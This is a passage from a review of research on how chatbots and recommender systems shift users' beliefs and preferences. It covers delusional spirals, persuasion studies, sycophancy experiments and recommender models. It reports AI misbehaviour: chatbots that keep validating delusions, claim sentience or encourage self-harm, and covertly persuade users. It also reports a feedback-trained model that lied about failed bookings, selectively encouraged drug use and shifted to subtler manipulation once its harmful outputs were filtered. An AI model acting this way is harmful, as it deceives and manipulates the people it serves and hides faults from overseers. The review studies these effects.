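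The original ChatGPT may also have had instructions and memories that the replay lacked. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, while the public uses an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the programming interface with the ChatGPT app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Anthropic also places its models in the middle of existing conversations in some of its safety tests, as Nicholls and colleagues note.

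### Three weeks with ChatGPT

The best-documented individual case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed it from his chat transcript in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he spent about 300 hours in the conversation and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him.

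Brooks began to stop believing in the discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the conversation. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was true at close to zero. But when the reporters had Gemini and Claude take over from ChatGPT partway through the transcript, both continued much as ChatGPT had. A second opinion may therefore help only if the second chatbot doesn't receive the first one's transcript. Starting a new conversation can remove the history that shapes a chatbot's replies, but it doesn't change what the user already believes.

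Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed part of the transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. Any one of these messages might have seemed like ordinary enthusiasm, but a tool that counted them could have flagged the pattern.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

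*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied a larger set of cases, using logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them contacted through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so much of the contact was spread over many separate chats.

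The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient". An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every message, using the three messages before it as context. To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement was very poor for some codes, including the one for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities.

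The paper classes more than 80% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in its text, and more than 70% in a chart that gives each participant equal weight. The category covers more than flattery. It includes messages that summarise what the user has just said to show understanding, as a good therapist also does, and these make up 36.3% of chatbot messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One told a user that an idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

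After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations also continued, on average, more than twice as long as they did after other messages.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to crises. The researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help after 56.4% of these messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

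The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Chatbots might praise those users just as much, in which case praise alone would not explain why others were harmed. The passages in *DelusionEval* come from the same collection of logs, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what users experience.

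### How common are these cases?

Researchers can study medical records without recruiting volunteers, but the records can be incomplete. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Notes can miss cases in which the patient never mentioned a chatbot and the psychiatrist didn't ask. The count also reveals little about the general public, because these people were already psychiatric patients. Even when a clinician or patient suspected a connection, the notes can't establish how the patient would have fared without the chatbot.

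OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. But people who don't use chatbots also have delusions, and Nicholls and colleagues point out that nobody can yet separate the cases that chatbots caused or worsened from those that merely coincided with chatbot use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, provides the broadest evidence from ordinary use. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

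About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted in a way that didn't reflect their values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

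These rates are low, but they vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Moderate or severe reality distortion usually escalated over the conversation, with the user seeking validation, receiving it and building on it. When users handed over value judgements or actions, the level of disempowerment potential more often stayed the same.

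Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average. A company that trained its model to win approval could make the problem worse. Conversations with this potential also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed.

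The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but the classifier could still rate a moderate case as severe. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, a few such mistakes in every 10,000 conversations would change the estimate a lot. The researchers also probably missed many cases, because they could count harm only when a user revealed it in the same conversation.

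Sharma and colleagues also argue that small cases of disempowerment compound. Someone who lets an assistant script a breakup, for example, makes their next decision in a life the script helped shape. This is another case of the moving reference point, since each later choice can make sense in the person's new circumstances even if those circumstances are wrong for them. The argument is plausible, but the study can't test it because, for privacy reasons, the researchers analysed single conversations and didn't follow anyone from one to the next.

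### Which comes first, the delusion or the conversation?

A person who is becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the delusion. The same objection applies to the link between romantic messages and longer conversations. Moore and colleagues allowed for how far into a conversation each message came, but not for how attached the user already was. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and keep talking.

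In a separate analysis of the same 19 users' logs, a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. In the earlier formula for drift, λ therefore seems to be closer to 1 for influence on the user than for influence on the chatbot. But the analysis can show only which messages tended to follow which, and an illness that was getting worse for other reasons could produce some of the same patterns.

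Existing illness doesn't explain every case, and the chatbot may contribute even when someone was already ill. Nicholls and colleagues describe reports involving people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, people who were isolated, short of sleep or using stimulants, and some people with no psychiatric history. Someone already vulnerable might have stayed well, or recovered sooner, if the chatbot had questioned the belief. An experiment could show how often this is true, but researchers could not ethically try to make anyone delusional.

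The replay experiments avoid part of this problem because they hold the user's messages fixed. The user may have been ill before opening the app, and the illness may have made the conversation longer. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o received the same messages, and GPT-4o produced delusional content about three times as often. Developers can therefore change how a chatbot responds to a delusion, whatever caused it, though the experiments don't show how much a better reply would have helped the user.

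## Do the effects of repeated AI use grow, level off or fade?

In the running example, sixty replies can move the user 60 points only if the early ones still have an effect when the later ones arrive. Whether they do depends on λ in the earlier drift formula, and drift has a ceiling only if λ is below 1. Estimating λ for real people requires questioning the same people more than once.

### How much of one conversation is left weeks later?

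In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued about political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. A month later, the researchers recontacted some of those who had talked to GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up with participants after five to ten months. AI persuaders had at first raised agreement with a policy by 12.9 points out of 100, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. When 2,782 people answered again, 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, talking to an AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, but made no detectable difference when people received another £1 months later.

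Other effects have lasted better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, a 2026 experiment with 400 people, found that a dialogue with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.41 SD. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot presented social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD.

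| What changed | Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | 2 weeks | All |
| Opinion of social media | Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Political views | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2 months | All |
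| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Political views | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | About 14% |

The topic discussed may explain some of these differences. The conspiracy dialogues addressed the evidence each person gave for their belief, and someone who has learned why that evidence fails may have little reason to return to the belief, whereas someone persuaded about housing or taxes continues to hear opposing arguments.

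The two political studies also suggest that effects fade more slowly over time. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than 14%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but the figures would make sense if most of an effect disappears within months and a small part lasts much longer.

Even influence that fades can build up if exchanges are frequent. If 40% of an effect is left after a month, about 3% of what remains fades each day. If every exchange added 1 point and each point faded at this rate, a user's drift would level off at about 5 points with one exchange a week, 33 points with one a day and 99 points with three a day. Fading therefore protects occasional users much better than heavy ones. If 14% of each point never faded, drift would keep growing, and the lasting part alone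 would reach 60 points after about 430 exchanges. These figures assume that the 300th exchange adds as much as the first, and following up on one conversation can't show whether that is true.

### Lasting, adding and strengthening

If a conversation moves the user from 30 to 35 and they stay there for months, its effect lasts. If five conversations each move the user 5 points, their effects add up. Earlier conversations might also strengthen later ones. For example, the fifth might move the user 10 points because the first four made them trust the assistant. An effect can last without adding up, for instance if hearing the same argument again makes no further difference.

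Each pattern needs its own kind of experiment.

| Pattern | An experiment that can detect it |
|---|---|
| An effect lasts | Randomly assign people to one persuasive conversation or a neutral one, and question them again weeks later |
| Effects add | Randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations, and question everyone equally long after the last one |
| Earlier effects strengthen later ones | Randomly assign people to earlier conversations that are persuasive or neutral, then randomly assign everyone to a new persuasive or neutral message, and see whether the new message has more effect on those persuaded before |

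The follow-ups to single conversations are all of the first kind. Studies of repeated use usually compare two groups week after week, and this comparison often can't separate the patterns. Suppose users of a flattering chatbot differ from other users by 0.2 SD in each of four weeks. The first week's effect may have lasted while later weeks added nothing, or each week's effect may have faded and a new one replaced it. To find out which happened, researchers would have to question people again some time after they stopped using the chatbot.

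### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues resembles the running example. They built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot.

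The effect of the covert arguments did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys. By the end of the study, the arguments had moved people by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers also had some users of the ordinary chatbot finish the study with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and this moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

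This is good evidence that a chatbot which waits for natural openings has little influence on a single political question. It is a weak test of whether effects add, because participants had so few conversations that mentioned basic income. Of the people with the covert chatbot, 40% never had one, and the average was only two or three in eight weeks. This was despite participants being supposed to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. Each conversation that mentioned basic income had an effect of about 0.015 SD, so it would take about 25 of them to match the open conversation, if their effects added in full.

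A chatbot can agree with a user about anything, so sycophancy doesn't depend on a particular topic coming up. Experiments on a chatbot's manner can therefore expose people to much more of the influence being tested than experiments on a single topic.

### Weeks of agreement and warmth

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical agreement could do harm.

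People usually preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD). But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them.

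The weaker preference for human advice appeared early and then persisted, so this effect seems to level off. The researchers took their last measurements as the conversations ended, so they can't say whether the effect would have lasted afterwards. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only the one for feeling understood by the chatbot rose over time, and it rose faster in the sycophantic group. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise can't have come from it learning about the user.

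The UK government's AI Security Institute took part in a larger study of warmth, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the coldest were formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

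Liking and attachment moved in opposite directions. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with warmer versions. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the approaching end rather than growing steadily more attached.

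The study by Kirk and colleagues has clearer evidence of growth in another comparison, between people randomly assigned to discuss personal, emotional topics and people assigned to discuss politics. The emotional group relied on the chatbot more, for example by wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The difference in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. Because everyone was due to have the same number of conversations, we can't tell from the study whether the effects of the conversations just added up or whether earlier conversations made later ones more powerful.

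People felt increasingly understood over three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot, but in the study of warmth this feeling declined over four weeks, and it declined faster with the warmer versions. The studies used different measures, models and numbers of conversations. People may also tire of jokes and displays of emotion sooner than they tire of agreement. Growth in one study is not enough to show that repeated use generally makes people feel closer to a chatbot.

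### One conversation or twenty?

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with a second experiment, in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and returned a month later. After a single conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how much people wanted AI companionship in future (1.3 points). After a month of conversations, the warm versions had increased this desire by 5.8 points. Beliefs about whether AI is actually conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.9 points after one conversation and 4.9 after a month.

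People in the month-long experiment had just been using the chatbot, while those in the other had last used it a month before, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the effects of many conversations added up. The results could look the same without any accumulation if a single conversation raised the wish for companionship by 6 points and the effect then faded. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. A better comparison would include people who had their only conversation on the last day, and people who had twenty and then waited a month.

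### Do earlier exchanges change the effect of later ones?

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated manipulation makes people slower to recover from it. The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks in which some replies were neutral and others were manipulative, using tactics such as false appeals to authority or urgency. They followed up after a day and after a week. Those who received three or more manipulative replies recovered 28% more slowly on average.

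If this is correct, λ would rise with use, and a rate of fading measured on new users would overstate how quickly the effects fade in long-standing ones. But the 28% is an association, and people who recover slowly may differ in other ways. The measure is also hard to interpret. After a week, appeals to authority scored 0.61 on a persistence index from 0 to 1, but neutral replies, which contained no manipulation, scored 0.32. About half of the higher score may therefore not come from manipulation.

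Influence can also weaken with repetition. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that an AI persuader became less effective over successive exchanges. People who had resisted its deceptive arguments were much less likely to follow its later advice. This did not happen with human persuaders. The participants may have learned to recognise the AI's style.

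In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that bias grew in a simpler setting. Their experiments involved 1,401 people in total. In one, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and their answers leaned slightly towards sad. An AI system trained on these answers leaned further towards sad, and new participants who saw its judgements became more inclined to answer "sad" too. Bias grew more when people interacted with AI than when they interacted with each other, and participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

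These experiments show each step of a feedback loop, in which people pass a bias to an AI system and the system passes a larger one back. But the system stayed the same while the new participants used it, so their bias would probably level off as it approached the system's. For the bias to keep growing, developers would have to retrain the system on the new answers and repeat the process. The experiments also tested quick judgements about pictures, which people may give up more easily than political or personal beliefs.

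Repeated use can have the opposite effect to a single use. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged over four weeks whether information was true or false. They did much better while an AI system was helping them, but when they judged new items without help afterwards, their accuracy declined from week to week. Fatigue could cause a similar decline, so we would need to compare these results with those of people who did the same tasks without any AI. If the help was responsible, someone who tested the system for only one session would have approved it even though it left people worse at the task.

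### Heavy users and people who leave

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The study detected no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

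That second finding doesn't show that harm builds up with use. As Li and colleagues point out, the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. To show that the extra use caused harm, researchers would have to vary it themselves, for example by randomly limiting some people to ten minutes a day.

The lack of significant effects in the MIT and OpenAI study also doesn't rule out real ones. With about 330 people for each way of talking to the chatbot, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. It would often miss smaller differences, including ones the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would help. And because every group used a chatbot, comparing the nine combinations couldn't reveal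 an effect they all shared.

Kirk and colleagues give a more informative null result. They estimate that warmth changed emotional health over the month by 0.00 SD, plus or minus 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects of warm versions compared with cold ones. Opposite effects on different people could still cancel out in that average. About 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, and the researchers estimate that the warm versions caused one extra such case for every 23 people who used them.

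Dropout can distort any of these results. In the sycophancy study, 84% of those with a chatbot completed all twelve sessions, and dropout was similar across the groups. Longer or more demanding studies may lose far more people. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults debated the same topic with the same chatbot once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished and 770 passed the quality checks. Those who remained were presumably more willing than most to argue with a chatbot, and perhaps more open to its arguments. If people who resented the chatbot left first, each week's average among those still present could rise even if nobody changed their mind.

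### Weeks of study and years of use

None of the experiments with repeated conversations lasted longer than eight weeks, whereas many people have used chatbots for years. The 0.034 SD effect of covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues measured at eight weeks could be as large as the effect ever gets. It could also reflect steady growth of about 0.004 SD a week, which would reach 0.22 SD after a year and 1.1 SD after five. The weekly surveys were too imprecise to distinguish these possibilities, since each estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD.

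Longer experiments are difficult in practice because chatbots change while researchers study them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The models in the experiments on agreement and warmth were already old when the results appeared. If researchers studied one fixed model for five years, hardly anyone would still be using it by the end. If they kept updating the model, they could not easily separate the effect of long use from that of new versions.

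Researchers could learn a lot without waiting five years. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects they found after one. Such a test could randomly assign people to a comparison group or to one, five or twenty conversations about the same policy, then ask everyone for their views a day, a month and six months after the last conversation. If, after six months, the views of people who had five or twenty conversations differed no more from the comparison group's than the views of people who had one, that would be strong evidence that repetition adds little lasting effect. If they still differed more, developers could estimate how much of each conversation's effect to count towards a limit on the total effect.

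## How can a recommender system shift its users' preferences unintentionally?

A recommender system can raise engagement by finding videos that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes to suit its videos. Both increase viewing time, so a company rewards both equally if it trains the system only to maximise viewing time.

A recommender system trained to increase viewing can shift its users' preferences without anyone planning it. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more videos exist for them or because people who have them click more predictably. If a series of recommendations happens to move users towards such a taste, they watch more, and training makes similar series more likely. Each recommendation in the series may be an ordinary video that the user was fairly likely to enjoy.

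### When changing someone pays

Carroll and colleagues quantify this incentive in their 2024 example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing, which earns no reward. Bob dislikes the first item, so the system loses 100 points. But the item also changes him, and he then values every further item at 100 points. The system's total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. From the third step on, the system has earned more by influencing Bob than it would have by doing nothing, and after ten steps its total is 800 points.

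The total depends on whose tastes do the scoring. Recommenders usually count clicks or viewing time as they happen, which amounts to maximising

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …,

where each term is the reward for one step as the user judges it in their state of mind (θ) at that step. Bob's original tastes score only the first item. If they scored every item, the best policy would be to show him no conspiracy content at all.

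Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about the horizon, the number of future steps over which a system adds up its rewards. Suppose that a person starts in situation s₀ with preferences θ_old, and that a particular action would change these permanently to θ_new and lead to situation s₁. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run. Suppose also that some policy π satisfies

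r̄(π, s₁, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never cause the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences the person's preferences. In words, if the changed person brings in more reward per step, changing them eventually pays, whatever it costs at first.

For example, a platform that gets a user to like hour-long videos might lose 60 minutes of viewing at first and then gain one minute a day. It would make up the loss after two months. Training that counted only a week of viewing would therefore discourage this change, while training that counted a year would encourage it.

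The theorem describes the best possible policy, which a real training process may never find. It also assumes that the change is certain and permanent, so it doesn't strictly apply to Bob, whose old tastes return whenever the system stops influencing him.

### Why short-sighted systems are no cure

A developer could try to remove the incentive by counting only the next click. This rules out influence that increases clicks only after several steps, but it can encourage other kinds. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more clicks than honest headlines at first, but users then lose trust in the recommendations and click less. A system that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, whereas one that also counts later clicks avoids it.

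YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports changes in watch time of less than 1% in live tests of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender. But each test compared one new component with the version of the recommender then in use, so the results don't show how much the whole system influences its users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a developer's attempt to build a short-sighted system may also fail. They consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become more predictable. A learner that gets no feedback on the later benefits of changing its users normally won't exploit the second option. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden"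 and show that a change in the training procedure can reveal it.

The study examined population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies their settings. Each copy still learns only from the latest result, but the procedure keeps the copies that score well, including any that do so because their earlier actions made the task easier.

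Krueger and colleagues first tested this in a simple game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner that ignores the future should defect. Ordinary learners did, but those trained in large populations often cooperated. Q-learning, another standard method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the researchers trained it without a population and set it to ignore future rewards. It tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it was usually also benefiting from having cooperated in the round before. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that a system can pursue later rewards when its designers meant it not to.

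They then simulated a news site. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top. Seeing an article always increases interest in its topic among users of that type, and users become more likely to return if they find it interesting and less likely if they don't. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with populations of 20 learners, which they compared every 10 steps.

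Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Among equally accurate learners, it caused more change than ordinary training if they were right more than 60% of the time, and less if they were weaker. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their finding shows only that the training procedure increased it.

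Companies may create a similar selection process without using this method. Suppose a company trains every version of its recommender only on the next click, but keeps whichever version has the most active users after three months. If that version keeps users active by changing their tastes, the company has selected it for changing them.

### Simulated users who follow the feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict such shifts before releasing a recommender. Because a company can see what its users choose but not what they prefer, the researchers trained a model on choices alone, using 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long. The model estimated a user's current preferences from their history and used these to predict the next choice. Repeating this step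 let it simulate how the user's preferences would change under a recommender they had never used. Its preference estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given the simulation's true rules.

The researchers then compared three recommenders. The long-horizon one moved users far from their original preferences and gathered them in one small region of the preference space. The short-horizon one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The third also had a long horizon, but a penalty for shifting preferences kept its users closer to their original ones.

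Each recommender's score was the sum of engagement as measured by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed if shown random content.

| Engagement as judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
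| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender's total was 35% below the short-horizon one's, which was 40% below the penalised one's. A company that looked only at the first row would have chosen the long-horizon recommender because its users were the most engaged, but with their original preferences, those users would have had almost no interest in its content.

These percentages don't measure how much better off users were. The researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise the same total they used to judge it, which gave it an advantage. They also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from manipulation, by making users with certain preferences choose more predictably. And the model of users could overestimate a harmful recommender's total. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender on the model's simulated users,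 the model's estimate of its total was 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. That estimate was still lower than the model's estimate for the penalised recommender.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reduce the process to one equation. They represent a user's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of the item, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After each recommendation, the user's preferences become

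p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how easily the user changes. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

Suppose η is 0.1 and a user initially rates an item at 0.5. If the system keeps recommending that item, the rating rises to 0.83 after 10 recommendations and 0.97 after 20. Any item the user likes even slightly will eventually get a nearly perfect rating this way, so Dean and Morgenstern call maximising ratings "almost trivial". High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender has found what its users like.

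If a recommender system keeps giving each user the closest available item, users with slightly different tastes move toward the same item until their tastes no longer differ. Even the closest match therefore changes a user's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this convergence "mode collapse" and show that a random mix of items on different sides of a user's tastes can keep those tastes nearly constant.

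All these results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people change. Dean and Morgenstern's model, for instance, leaves out boredom, which would push users away from repeated content. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with political preferences. The simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing views, which the recommender could exploit. The review *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that such assumptions may limit how well simulations apply to real users, while studies on real platforms tend to be short and subject to the companies' policies.

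### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms avoids some of these problems. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one video in a feed of about 400 a day.

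The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the effect on overall use had faded. The reminders only advised users to go to bed, so someone inspecting them would have found nothing harmful.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they would watch it. The reminders produced that evidence, and the recommender changed what it offered next. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the first group's feeds than in the other group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Topics that often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most.

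The reminder had a lasting effect partly because it changed the recommender. In the running example, each reply has to push the user again, but here one small change altered thousands of later recommendations. A test that held the recommender fixed would have missed this part of the effect.

The experiment doesn't establish that anyone's tastes changed. Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender discovered existing tastes, and users did watch a larger share of what it offered in almost every category. But many people who enjoy videos at 3 a.m. would still rather be asleep, and we can't tell from viewing figures which they would choose on reflection. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came from these additional viewers, one clip of less than 30 seconds nearly doubled their late-night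 use.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Training a chatbot on its users' reactions creates much the same incentive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before training, the model behaved well in almost all the test situations. Afterwards, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, agreed with extreme political views and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

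In one of their set-ups, which resembles Bob's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded this. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about them, encouraged only their drug habits, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

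Many of these replies would fail inspection, so the main problem here is a fault that affects few users, rather than acceptable replies adding up. But one fault became harder to see when the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, a question that could pass for helpful advice on its own.

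A chatbot can learn manipulation without a long horizon, since these were trained over a horizon of only one or two exchanges. Horizons of up to ten exchanges added little, but the researchers think this was because their training method became unstable. The study involved no real users, and the models were small even for 2024.

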